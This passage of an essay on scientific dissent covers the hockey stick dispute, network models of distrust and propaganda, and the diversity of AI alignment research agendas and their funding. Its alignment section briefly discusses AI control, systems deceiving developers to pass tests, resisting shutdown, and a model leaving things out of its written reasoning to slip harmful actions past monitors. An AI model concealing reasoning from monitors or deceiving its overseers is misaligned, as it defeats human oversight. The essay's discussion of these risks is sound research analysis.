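Experimental groups work for a short time on problems whose answers the experimenter already knows. Publication records cover whole careers but show what scientists published, not what they believed.

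In 2019 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin published *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* The title alludes to a remark by the physicist Max Planck that new ideas win because their opponents eventually die. The economists compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose stars lived. After a star's death, former collaborators published less in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

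This is some of the best evidence that real fields can have too little variety, because early deaths have little to do with whether a star's ideas were right. It also shows that a leader's persistence can reduce variety in a field. But the study does not show that the stars were stubborn. Few of them controlled grants or journals when they died, and the economists think outsiders were often simply reluctant to challenge a leader.

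Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans asked in 2019 whether claims are more likely to hold up when several independent groups have made them. They compared 51,292 published claims about how drugs and other chemicals affect genes with the results of a large program of automated experiments. Claims from a single paper held up 19% more often than expected by chance, and claims from several papers did so 45.5% more often (95% confidence interval 21.8 to 74.2%).

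They then looked at 2,493 claims with two or more published findings. Claims held up less often when they came from centralized communities, in which the same authors contributed to many of the papers and used similar methods. Reports that share authors and methods probably also share mistakes, as in the earlier example of drug researchers who repeat a colleague's conclusion. Independent teams can avoid this even when they agree with each other.

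Kitcher expected the pursuit of credit to draw some scientists to neglected approaches. In 2015 Jacob Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans used millions of biomedical abstracts to examine how well this works. They classified each paper by whether it introduced new chemicals and new relationships between chemicals or returned to known ones. The most innovative kinds of paper were rare. They were more likely than conservative papers to have a high impact, but not by enough to make up for the greater risk that innovative research would produce nothing to publish.

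Failed projects leave no publications, so Foster and colleagues had to infer the risk of failure. If they are right, ordinary scientific credit rewards unusual work less than Kitcher's imaginary prize does. This strengthens the case for Wu and O'Connor's proposal that funders should pay for some unusual work directly.

Larger fields do not seem to make it easier for new work to gain attention. In a 2021 study, Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. As fields grew, citations became more concentrated on papers that were already well known, and new papers became less likely to join them. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000.

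In the simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues, larger groups needed less protection against early agreement because they collected more data. But the simulated researchers could take in everything they were shown, whereas nobody can read 100,000 papers a year. However, citations measure attention, and a field may also keep citing the same papers because they are right. Evans worked on three of these four studies, so they aren't fully independent of one another by the standard he and Danchev proposed.

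### Continental drift and *Homo floresiensis*

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Many North American geologists rejected the idea in the 1920s and largely ignored it for some 30 years.

In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that American geologists rejected drift because it clashed with their ideas about good scientific method. In her account, those ideas made them wary of anyone who seemed to start from a grand theory and then look for facts to support it. She disputes the usual explanation, that nobody could say what moved the continents. By about 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested that slow currents in the hot rock below could carry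 them, and this changed few American minds.

The theory of continental drift was better received outside the United States. Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist who firmly believed in drift, went to South America in the 1920s to compare its rocks with those of his own country. The Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for the trip, although most American geologists thought such work unpromising.

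Much of the evidence that changed geologists' minds about continental drift came from people who had not set out to defend it. In the 1950s British physicists were studying the magnetism that rocks retain from the time they formed. One of them, Keith Runcorn, first explained his results by supposing that the Earth's poles had moved relative to its surface as a whole. He accepted drift after rocks from Europe and North America gave different positions for the ancient pole. In the 1960s studies of the ocean floor persuaded most of the remaining skeptics.

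The case fits premise 1 fairly well, since a field that neglected a correct theory later had to catch up. It gives only mixed support to premise 2, the claim that rival approaches survive only if some researchers firmly believe in them. Du Toit's conviction helped the theory survive, but Runcorn produced important evidence for it while he still doubted it.

It is also hard to say how much the neglect of drift set geology back. Geologists in the 1920s lacked the sensitive magnetometers and ocean surveys that later settled the question, so more work on drift might mostly have turned up more matching fossils. Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber argued in 2012 that the theory was worth pursuing even then. Geologists at the time could have pursued it without believing it.

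In the dispute over *Homo floresiensis*, the skeptics were probably wrong but may still have been useful. In 2003 archaeologists on the Indonesian island of Flores found the skeleton of an adult about a meter tall, with a brain roughly the size of a chimpanzee's. The discoverers announced a new human species the following year. Critics thought the skeleton belonged to a modern human with a growth disorder, such as microcephaly, which causes an abnormally small head.

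Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt used the debate over *Homo floresiensis* in 2013 to argue that disagreement between peers can be valuable. Researchers in that debate reconstructed the brain's shape from skull scans, compared it with the brains of people with microcephaly, and studied the wrist and foot bones. De Cruz and De Smedt concluded that disagreement helps most when scientists stay open to a peer's evidence and arguments without immediately deferring to the peer's conclusion.

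In 2016 researchers reported similarly small remains from another site on the island. These were about 700,000 years old, much older than any known *Homo sapiens*, so a growth disorder in modern humans can't explain them.

The critics' alternative gave researchers a good reason to make specific comparisons, but a scientist undecided between a new species and a disease would have had the same reason. Scientists would probably have examined such a strange find closely anyway, so the debate is weak evidence that anyone needed to stand firm.

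### Which dissenters history remembers

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often dissent succeeds, because people are more likely to remember dissenters who turned out to be right. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of every 1,000 dissenting research programs are right, and that historians cover 80% of those but only 2% of the rest. They would then cover 16 programs that were right and about 20 that were wrong. A reader who treated these as a fair sample would think that dissenters are right about 45% of the time, when the true figure is 2%.

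This *selection bias* can also make stubbornness look more useful than it is. Warren and Marshall persisted until other laboratories confirmed their work on ulcers, and they became famous. Equally stubborn people who spent their careers on a mistake are mostly forgotten. Nearly all successful dissenters persisted, but we can't infer from this how likely a persistent dissenter is to succeed.

The historical record also omits some failures of the opposite kind, because if a community abandons a correct theory and nobody returns to it, historians won't know that the theory was correct. We know that rejecting continental drift was a mistake because scientists eventually accepted the theory. We therefore can't use historical cases to work out how often communities agree too early, and we would need to know that to judge how much extra dissent they should encourage.

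Researchers can reduce the bias by choosing cases without regard to who was right. Azoulay and colleagues did this by selecting fields in which a star scientist had died, and Danchev and colleagues by testing a large set of published claims. De Cruz and De Smedt chose a dispute that was still open. A historian could estimate a dissenter's chances by listing every minority position in a field's journals in a given year and finding out what became of each one, including those nobody has mentioned since.

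## When dissent harms a research community

A dissenter who is wrong may waste only their own career, but some dissent takes up years of other researchers' time. Biddle and Leuschner (2015) argue in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* that certain kinds of dissent slow research. Their main example is a campaign against a graph.

In 1998 the climate scientists Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published an estimate of temperatures back to 1400, based on tree rings and other natural records. A year later they extended it back to the year 1000. Their graph became known as the hockey stick because the line stays fairly level for centuries and then rises sharply in the twentieth century.

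Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, attacked the graph twice. In 2003 they argued that its data were bad, but they had used an incorrect version of the data set. In 2005 they criticized the statistics. Mann's team had used principal component analysis, which reduces many series of measurements to a few underlying patterns. McIntyre and McKitrick reported that centering the tree-ring data on the twentieth-century average produced the hockey stick, but centering them on the average for 1400 to 1980 did not. Other researchers replied that the second method also produced the hockey stick, and that McIntyre and McKitrick had discarded it as noise by keeping too few of these patterns.

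By then the dispute had reached Congress. Senator James Inhofe had used the first paper to oppose a climate bill. In 2005 Congressman Joe Barton wrote to Mann demanding his funding sources, computer code and a detailed history of his research. Barton had no authority to compel an answer, but Mann felt threatened, took legal advice and lost a lot of working time. Two reports for members of Congress followed. A National Academy of Sciences panel largely supported the graph, while a report Barton had commissioned from the statistician Edward Wegman repeated the critics' conclusions. Barton then held hearings.

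Biddle and Leuschner think such dissent harms research by forcing scientists to keep answering objections they have already answered, and by making others afraid to study a topic or state their conclusions plainly. The first harm is well documented in Mann's case, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) have tended to underestimate emissions and sea level rise, and a few scientists have said that they hold back for fear of attack. But scientists also tend to worry more about false alarms than about missed dangers, which could also explain the underestimates.

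### Four conditions for harmful dissent

It is hard to say what makes this dissent worse than other dissent. By Biddle and Leuschner's account, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the IPCC. Kuhn's normal scientists also want particular results, and Kitcher's prize-seekers divide their labor well for selfish reasons, so neither the institute's wish for a particular result nor its use of money seems enough to make this dissent worse. Dissent from people who care nothing for the truth probably does harm, but motives are hard to prove, and some climate skeptics are sincere.

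Biddle and Leuschner therefore propose four conditions that don't mention motives. Dissent from a hypothesis is harmful to knowledge if all of them hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
4. Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

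Research on bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles estrogen, illustrates the middle two conditions. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked the chemical to ill effects, but no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to estrogen. This choice lowered the risk of a false alarm, which would have hurt the manufacturers, but raised the risk of missing a real danger, which would have hurt the public. It also broke toxicologists' explicit rule that researchers should choose animals that respond to the kind of substance under study.

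Biddle and Leuschner include the first condition because bad research often harms nobody. If someone published a shoddy attack on Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative, physicists would ignore it, and no congressman would ask for their emails. Climate scientists can't ignore bad papers so easily, because think tanks and newspapers promote those papers. Biddle and Leuschner accept that dissent could meet all four conditions and do no damage in a society organized differently. Their conditions identify dissent that powerful people are likely to promote, and the promotion causes most of the harm.

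### The search for a reliable test

Even this limited test has critics. De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that the usual criteria for identifying inappropriate dissent are all flawed. In *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021), Miller reports two of their objections to Biddle and Leuschner.

One problem is that the third condition misses clear cases of harmful dissent. It doesn't cover people who deny that HIV causes AIDS or who call childhood vaccines unsafe, because they are working against the drug companies' interests. Biddle and Leuschner offered sufficient conditions, not necessary ones, so these cases don't refute them, but a test that misses AIDS denial isn't much use as a general guide.

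The other objection is that scientists who disagree often also disagree about whether somebody has violated standards. In the hockey stick dispute, each side could say that the other had mishandled the data, and an outsider would have to settle the scientific question before applying the test.

Looking at who pays for research doesn't solve the problem either. Furman's review of *The Fight against Doubt* gives two of the book's examples. Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the IPCC, had investments in alternative energy. A rule against financial interests would silence them along with the tobacco companies' scientists.

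Miller agrees with parts of this criticism and offers a replacement. On his view, dissent is inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, if relying on it would distribute the risks of error unjustly, or if it uses standards of evidence outside a workable range. A field that now requires a significance level of 5% could reasonably require 4.6% or 6%, but not 45%, which would allow results barely distinguishable from chance. Researchers also may not design a study so that it is very unlikely to produce an unwelcome result. For example, in one experiment, almost all the ladybugs that ate a genetically modified corn were dead after eight days. In the next, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe.

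The condition about evidence is a good one, and reviewers can apply it to a single study without deciding whether its author is a bad dissenter. The condition about justice is less convincing. If a dissenting view would put vulnerable people at risk, that is a reason not to base policy on it yet, but only a weak reason to stop investigating it, since the view may still be true.

The condition about justice is also hard to apply when the two sides disagree about the risks. AIDS denialists, for example, say the drugs cause the disease. Miller answers that we should rely on whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge. He trusts a consensus more if its members use terms in the same way, draw on many kinds of evidence and come from varied backgrounds. This is sensible advice for a health minister. But in 1980 the view that stomach acid causes ulcers had support from physiology, drug treatment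 and surgery, so it would have done fairly well by Miller's criteria against Warren and Marshall's view.

If no test is reliable, fighting dissenters directly may be a mistake. The abstract of *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* calls it "both misguided and dangerous." In *Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust*, Intemann and de Melo-Martín recommend building trust between scientists and the public. Their main case is Thabo Mbeki, the South African president who turned to AIDS denialists after he began to suspect mainstream scientists of racism. Furman puts the avoidable deaths at 330,000. She argues that the denialists would not have mattered if Mbeki had trusted the mainstream.

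Public trust would have helped Mann less, because he had to answer a hostile congressman whatever the public thought. Leuschner replied in 2018 that it is reasonable to worry about wrongly disqualifying dissenters, but that somebody has to expose doubt manufactured by interested parties. A journalist can do this without a general theory of bad dissent, by showing that a company paid for a study and chose a strain of rat insensitive to the substance being tested. Readers can then judge the study for themselves.

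### Biased data and mutual distrust

Network models show how dissent can harm a community even when nobody harasses anyone. In Zollman's model, researchers with extreme priors change their minds slowly, but enough data would move them. In 2015 Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added an *intransigently biased agent*, who never updates. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall 2017) describes this agent as testing only the worse option and getting artificially good results.

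A simplified example shows why one such agent can hold back a whole network. Suppose one drug cures 60% of patients and a worse one cures 50%, but a biased researcher's trials of the worse drug show 70%. Nine honest researchers see all the results, weigh them equally and use whichever drug has the higher recorded cure rate. Once all nine use the better drug, the only new data on the worse one are biased, so its recorded rate rises. When it passes 60%, the nine switch back, and their results lower it again.

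The worse drug's recorded success rate is 60% when half of its trials are honest and half are biased. The honest researchers must therefore match every biased trial with an honest one for as long as the biased researcher continues. If everyone runs the same number of trials, the honest researchers spend about one round in nine on the worse drug and never settle which drug is better. If the biased trials showed a success rate of only 55%, the worse drug would still look worse, and the bias would do no lasting damage.

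Holman and Bruner's remedy is to let researchers give less weight to a colleague whose results look very unlikely given what they already believe. This helps a great deal, but the biased agent still influences some researchers, because once they have absorbed enough biased data, more of it looks plausible.

But distrust can also split a community of honest people. O'Connor and Weatherall give the example of Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. Some doctors believe it can persist after a short course of antibiotics and that patients then need months of treatment. Most doctors disagree, and controlled trials found no benefit from long treatment. The minority points to studies in which macaques still tested positive after intensive antibiotics. Both sides seem to want to help patients, and both can read the same papers. Yet the majority dismisses the minority as quacks, and the minority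 suspects the majority of serving insurance companies.

To see whether such distrust is enough to cause a lasting split, O'Connor and Weatherall changed one feature of Zollman's 2007 model. Everyone still sees everyone's results, and all the results are honest, but researchers now discount results from people who disagree with them. If two researchers' credences differ by *d*, and *m* measures how quickly trust falls as disagreement grows, then a researcher who sees the other's data moves only a fraction 1 − *md* of the way she would have moved if she had trusted the data completely. If *md* is 1 or more, she doesn't move at all.

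Suppose a new treatment works either 60% or 40% of the time, and *m* is 2. Ian has a credence of 0.6 that the treatment is the better option, and Jill has a credence of 0.2. Ian tries it on ten patients and it works for seven, which raises his credence to 0.88. If Jill trusted his data fully, she would move to 0.56 and start using the treatment herself. Because their credences differ by 0.4, she moves only a fifth of the way to 0.56, reaching 0.27. Although Ian's evidence was good and he reported it honestly, the gap between them has grown from 0.4 to 0.61. Jill therefore ignores his next result, and she will keep ignoring his results unless he loses much of his confidence.

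Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 40% of simulated communities agreed on the better option, 10% agreed on the worse one, and 50% split permanently. These shares depend on the settings, and a run counted as split even if only one researcher held out. When *m* was 1, splits always ended eventually, but agreement took two or three times as long as with full trust. At higher values of *m*, splits became permanent and more researchers ended up with the false belief. Outcomes were usually even worse when researchers treated a distrusted colleague's data as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

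This diversity has stopped being transient and no longer helps the community. The holdouts use the old treatment, whose success rate everybody already knows, so they produce no new information. Steadfastness alone does not have this effect, since the steadfast researchers in Justin and colleagues' simulations still accepted everyone's data.

So distrust protects a community from a biased agent, but it can also cause division when no one is biased. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose results persistently differ from most other people's, instead of sources whose opinions differ from one's own. This rule is better, but it would also cast doubt on an honest researcher with a better instrument. For a dispute like the one over Lyme disease, they propose that independent researchers review the evidence, since each camp may trust a neutral group more than it trusts the opposing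 camp.

Someone who wants to delay regulation may be able to mislead policy makers without misleading scientists. *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, by Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, extends a model of scientists to include policy makers, who run no experiments, and a propagandist, who shows them only the real results that favor the worse option. The scientists can agree on the truth while the policy makers become confident of the opposite. Small studies make this easier because they more often point the wrong way by chance. If a drug cures 60% of patients, about 17% of ten-patient trials will show it curing fewer than half, compared with about 2% of hundred-patient trials.

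### Decisions that cannot wait

Delay is most harmful when a decision is urgent. In *Scientific Disagreements, Fast Science and Higher-Order Evidence*, Friedman and Šešelja (2023) call research *fast science* when scientists must tell policy makers whether to rely on a hypothesis now, because waiting for more evidence could cause serious harm. The best argument for steadfastness was that further evidence would settle the dispute, but in fast science that evidence may come too late.

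Their example is the dispute over how COVID-19 spreads. In April 2020 a group of scientists warned the World Health Organization (WHO) that the virus seemed to travel through the air. The WHO thought it spread mainly through larger droplets and close contact, partly because nobody had managed to grow the virus from air samples. In July, 239 scientists signed a commentary calling for precautions such as better ventilation. They pointed out that the evidence for the other routes was also incomplete. The WHO conceded that airborne spread was possible in some settings but didn't base its general advice on it. By the end of 2021 it had accepted that the virus spreads through the air.

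Friedman and Šešelja leave open whether the direct evidence should have persuaded the WHO in July 2020. They argue that the commentary was also *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how well someone has judged the evidence. Such evidence is stronger when the people providing it have relevant expertise, use a reliable channel, come from varied backgrounds and are numerous. The commentary did well on all four counts. By contrast, a 2015 statement denying that there was a scientific consensus on the safety of genetically modified food had more than 300 signatories, but anyone with a law degree or a doctorate in any of a wide range of fields could sign it.

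Even when the signatories are experts, a list of signatures doesn't show how many other experts refused to sign. The 239 names proved that informed people disagreed with the WHO, but not that most did.

The WHO may not have needed to know who was right about airborne spread before recommending ventilation. Suppose it thought airborne spread was 10% likely to matter, while its critics thought it was 90% likely. Suppose also that ventilation would cost a twentieth of the harm it would prevent if the critics were right. Ventilation would then be worthwhile at any probability above 5%, so both sides should have recommended it. An authority can take a cheap precaution while researchers go on disagreeing. The case for expensive measures, such as cutting the use of fossil fuels, depends much more on how likely the danger is, so their opponents have more to gain by manufacturing doubt.

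### Rules for productive disagreement

Some philosophers have asked how scientists should disagree, instead of which dissenters to exclude. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), Helen Longino set out four conditions for productive criticism. A community needs recognized places to publish criticism. Its members must respond to criticism and sometimes change their minds because of it, which she calls *uptake*. They need some shared standards that critics can appeal to. And they must have *tempered equality* of intellectual authority, so that arguments count according to their merit and the speaker's competence, not the speaker's power.

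The hockey stick dispute met several of these conditions at first. McIntyre and McKitrick published in journals and appealed to statistical standards that Mann's team also recognized, and other scientists checked their claims. The academy's panel agreed that the way Mann's team centered its data tends to distort the shape of such graphs, but found that this made little difference to the result. Their dissent therefore had some value, even though their main conclusion was wrong.

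Uptake is harder to assess later on. Wegman's report repeated objections that climate scientists thought they had answered, but the critics didn't accept the answers. Miller asks who should judge whether dissenters have ignored criticism, and when a community may move on. Violations of tempered equality are clearer. Barton's letters put political power behind one side of a statistical argument, and anyone can see that this was wrong without knowing who was right about tree rings. Tempered equality also required climate scientists not to dismiss McIntyre and McKitrick merely for being outsiders.

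In *Withstanding tensions*, Straßer, Šešelja and Wieland propose a norm for individual scientists called *epistemic toleration*. It applies when a scientist thinks an opponent's position is mistaken but sees signs that the opponent may have reasoned well. In her lectures on the idea, Šešelja lists signs such as a long debate, the number and expertise of the people on each side, and a difference in what they value in a theory. For example, one side may care more about fit with the data and the other about explanatory power.

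Toleration requires a scientist to treat an opponent's position as possibly rational. It also requires her to take the position seriously as a challenge to her own and stay in critical exchange with the opponent. In practice, she shouldn't publicly dismiss the rival research as futile, whether in teaching or in funding decisions. Journal editors shouldn't reject authors for belonging to the wrong camp, and they should invite the camps to comment on each other's papers. These duties end when there is good reason to think a position futile. This limit resembles Fleisher's ban on endorsing claims known to be false.

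In 2005 scientists plausibly owed these duties to McIntyre and McKitrick. The two lacked expertise in climate science, but their objection was statistical and others could check it. Scientists who reran the analysis did what toleration requires. Toleration did not require Mann to give Barton his research history, because Barton was not offering a scientific argument.

Signs of rational disagreement, such as a debate that lasts for decades and has experts on both sides, become less reliable once somebody has a stake in the outcome. Money can produce both, so the tobacco industry could have bought its scientists some claim to toleration. A scientist therefore also has to ask whether the other side is still producing new arguments. If it is only repeating old ones, she can refer to a published answer and get on with her work, as long as she is still willing to read new objections.

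Even a good reply to dissent can do harm. Aird (2025), in *On the Perils of Engaging*, points out that discussions of whether to engage with climate denial or opposition to vaccines have overlooked the risks to onlookers. An audience may conclude from a public debate that the question is still open, however badly one side argues. A scientist can reduce this risk by replying in a journal, where most readers can check the argument, but this helps little when the objection has already appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*.

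## The debate over contrarian agendas in AI alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Researchers disagree about which agendas, or lines of research, could succeed, largely because nobody can yet test a method on the far more capable systems it will eventually have to control. Some expect those systems to be similar enough to current ones that improved versions of today's methods will work. Others think a system able to deceive its developers would pass their tests and misbehave later, so success now proves little. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Researchers who accept that trend can still disagree about whether it will last.

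### Where the people and the money are

The most detailed survey of the field is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), by the consultancy Arb Research. The reviewers sorted work from the year ending in November 2025 into about 70 agendas and guessed how many people work full time on most of them. They spent only about two hours on each entry, so the numbers are rough.

| Agenda | Aim | Estimated full-time staff |
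|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model through training until its outputs look right | Over 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a model | 100–200 |
| Safeguards | Surround a model with filters and monitors | Over 100 |
| Sparse coding | Split a model's internal signals into understandable features | 50–100 |
| Control | Get useful work safely out of models that may be hostile | 5–50 |
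| Natural abstractions | Explain how minds form concepts and could share them | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Find the brain circuits behind human social instincts | 1–5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of aligned agents | 3 |

The review lists nine agendas under theory and gives staff estimates for eight of them. Those estimates add up to between 14 and 73 people. Even the upper figure is below the lowest guess for reverse engineering alone.

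Arb Research's figure of 500 people for iterative alignment should be treated with caution because it includes, "in some sense," the post-training teams at most AI companies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that all of technical AI safety has about 600 full-time workers, up from 300 in 2022. It is unlikely that 500 of them work on one agenda, so the two estimates must define the field differently. Theorists are a small minority on either count. The review's *Methodology* also notes that it mostly captures public work that people can already write papers about, so it probably misses some unusual early-stage projects.

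Alignment problems also get uneven attention. In Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), 24 agendas address the difficulty of specifying human values, and only six address the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist shutdown or modification.

Funding has grown faster than the workforce. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest charitable funder. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organization led by Geoffrey Irving. It has also approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which developed AI control. The UK AI Security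 Institute, a government body, has raised £27 million for its Alignment Project and announced the first 60 grants.

None of these funders breaks its total down by agenda, and Arb Research doesn't collate funding, so it is hard to estimate what share reaches unpopular work. But Coefficient Giving will probably provide more than half of the charitable money for AI safety in 2026, so its staff can largely decide whether a small agenda survives.

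AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability, which studies what happens inside models, and evaluations, which test how models behave and what they can do, and least enthusiastic about theory. Yet they also thought that current research was not on track to solve alignment and did not cover many plausible approaches. AE Studio is a software company that works on neglected approaches, so it had an interest in that last finding. It also recruited nearly all the respondents through two internet forums.

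The 53 specialists in *Expert Survey* (2025) had similar preferences. They rated 105 research areas for importance and tractability, and the survey multiplied the two ratings to score each area's promise. Forecasting AI capabilities scored highest, and six of the top ten areas concerned evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The score does not account for how many people already work on an area, although Kitcher's ten-researcher example shows that this affects where the next person is most useful. Even if all the ratings were correct, they would therefore not be enough to determine where the next researcher should go.

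### What counts as contrarian now

The clearest contrarian agendas today are theoretical. Researchers in agent foundations, for example, look for mathematical accounts of agency and goals that would hold for any kind of AI. Few people work on agent foundations, and surveys suggest that most researchers find theory unpromising. Its small size alone would not make it contrarian, since some agendas are small because they are new.

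The worries behind this work are no longer unusual. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) has a section on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Most of its other headings concern practical tasks, such as evaluating systems and verifying that they work as specified. Theorists today disagree with their colleagues mostly about methods, and much less about whether there is a danger.

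The reputations of alignment agendas have changed quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley made agent foundations its main program when the field was tiny, then turned to policy and public communication in 2024. By contrast, the leading AI companies were working on control, which starts from the assumption that a model may be trying to sabotage its overseers, within a few years of Redwood Research's first papers. Sparse coding is still popular, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave it lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results.

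Funders can also favor agendas that most researchers don't. The 2025 review lists Irving among the people behind asymptotic guarantees, a theoretical agenda with five to ten staff. Coefficient Giving has put $10 million toward an institute, founded by the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman, that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Theoretical work may not stay contrarian for long if much of this money goes to it.

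### The case for contrarian work

The oldest of these arguments treats research as a portfolio. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2017) pointed out that research groups make different assumptions about future AI, such as how similar it will be to present systems and whether it will be one unified agent or many separate parts. Nobody knew which assumptions were right, so she wanted groups to cover as many reasonable ones as possible, making it "more likely that at least some of us will be right." She called MIRI's research "somewhat controversial" but useful, because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions. She also suggested that funders filter proposals for quality and then hold a lottery, much as Wu and O'Connor did later.

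One of the neglected assumptions Krakovna listed was that AI would consist of separate parts, some of which could check the others. That describes today's products fairly well. *AI in 2025* (2025), the editorial that accompanies the Arb Research review, points out that a consumer "model" is now several models, because filter models screen its inputs and outputs. But her list also included less common training algorithms, such as evolution strategies, which have mattered much less so far. Some bets in a portfolio are expected to fail, so this record isn't evidence against the approach, though a single success is only weak evidence for it.

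AE Studio makes a similar argument. If there is any chance that the dominant agendas have reached a local maximum, better than similar approaches but worse than some very different ones, then trying many neglected approaches explores more of the alternatives. The company adds that breakthroughs often come from ideas that seemed "implausible, heretical, or otherwise far-fetched—until they work." It offered ten ideas, several drawn from its earlier work on brain-computer interfaces. They include reverse-engineering how the brain produces empathy, training AI on signals from people's brains, and lobbying governments to fund alignment research. The British government has since begun funding such research.

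AE Studio admits that many of its ideas may be ill-conceived. Its argument is weak because it requires only a "nonzero probability" that the popular agendas are stuck, and every field always has some chance of being stuck. Whether to move researchers to the neglected ideas depends on how large that probability is and how likely those ideas are to do better.

Adam Shimi, then at the alignment company Conjecture, based his argument on the history of science. "Research advances through productive mistakes, not perfect answers," he wrote in 2022. Copernicus's system at first predicted the planets' positions less well than Ptolemy's. Einstein built on many unconvincing attempts to unify mechanics and electromagnetism. Shimi found reasons to doubt all the main theoretical agendas of the time. He doubted, for instance, that anyone would build brain-like AI before other kinds, but thought research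 on it had clarified how an AI might learn values. He would not have bet on any existing proposal, yet he wanted more work on all of them because each uncovered evidence that the others did not.

A commenter replied that a lot of garbage must also have looked like garbage at the time. Shimi chose ideas that led somewhere, so his examples have the selection bias common to famous cases. The commenter also noted that alignment researchers need to solve one particular problem, unlike researchers in most past science. A failed theory in physics can prove useful for another problem, and historians will count that as progress.

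Companies and funders say they want variety as well. Mia Glaese of OpenAI told Computer Weekly that the hardest problems need "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches." OpenAI gave similar reasons for its grant to the Alignment Project.

Manifund, which gives small budgets to individual grantmakers, argues that many part-time funders will notice opportunities that a few professionals miss. Its best example is Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside models during training. In 2023, four of Manifund's grantmakers gave Timaeus $143,000 to get started. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, and Manifund calculates that if its grants had been investments, its stake would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. But Manifund chose this example from among its successes, and a large later grant shows only that another funder liked the work. It is still unknown whether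 the research will help to align AI.

A better argument for variety is that AI developers combine several alignment methods, in what *AI in 2025* describes as a stack of individually weak techniques. In Kitcher's example, by contrast, exactly one method could succeed. Suppose three monitors each miss 20% of a model's harmful actions. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of harmful actions get past all three. If all three rely on the model's written reasoning, and the model learns to leave things out of it, as many as 20% could get past. Another monitor of the same kind would then add almost nothing, while an unusual method could add a lot by catching actions the monitors miss, even if it catches fewer overall.

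A contrarian can make a specific case for her method by showing that it would fail in different cases from the popular ones. This may be hard, because AI companies don't disclose their full stacks and outsiders can't measure how far the failures overlap.

### The case against

If capable people start from different assumptions and converge, they may have found something. John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, said in an interview that researchers tend to converge the longer they stay in the field. He said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had come from very different directions and were all working on basically the same problem, which was what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. A forum writer who discussed the interview concluded that such researchers should continue with similar agendas rather than diversify for its own sake.

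As with Danchev and colleagues' claims about drugs and genes, agreement is better evidence when people reach it independently, but these three wrote for the same forum. Their agreement is also an odd argument against contrarians, because only a handful of researchers now work full-time on the problem they converged on, while hundreds have converged on training and evaluating current models. A newcomer who takes convergence as a guide must decide whether to give three experienced theorists more weight than the rest of the field.

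AE Studio suspects that researchers converge on evaluations and interpretability because progress there is tangible, measurable and prestigious. That would fit Foster and colleagues' findings about credit for unusual work in biomedicine. However, the survey didn't ask researchers about their motives. They may also favor work with measurable results because measurement lets them discover their mistakes.

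Another objection is that pursuing a variety of agendas uses up scarce people. Leaders of the field who met in February 2026 broadly agreed that a lack of talent, more than a lack of money, was holding the field back. The shortage is presumably of people experienced enough to lead a project and supervise others, not of beginners, since more than 2,000 people are expected to finish research fellowships this year. A new agenda needs several of these experienced people before it produces anything, much like Kitcher's methods that require a critical mass of researchers.

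The commenter who answered Shimi wanted variety but doubted that individuals should aim for it. He wrote that people who try hard to be different may give up principled thinking too early, and he thought he had sometimes done so himself. He preferred that many people think carefully about the problem and let variety result. Another forum writer thought the best number of conceptual approaches was five to seven, or fewer. In this writer's view, three or four sound approaches would together capture nearly all the complexity of human values, and developers are more likely to use approaches that already have momentum. The numbers are a personal judgment, and the argument assumes that the existing approaches are sound, which contrarians deny.

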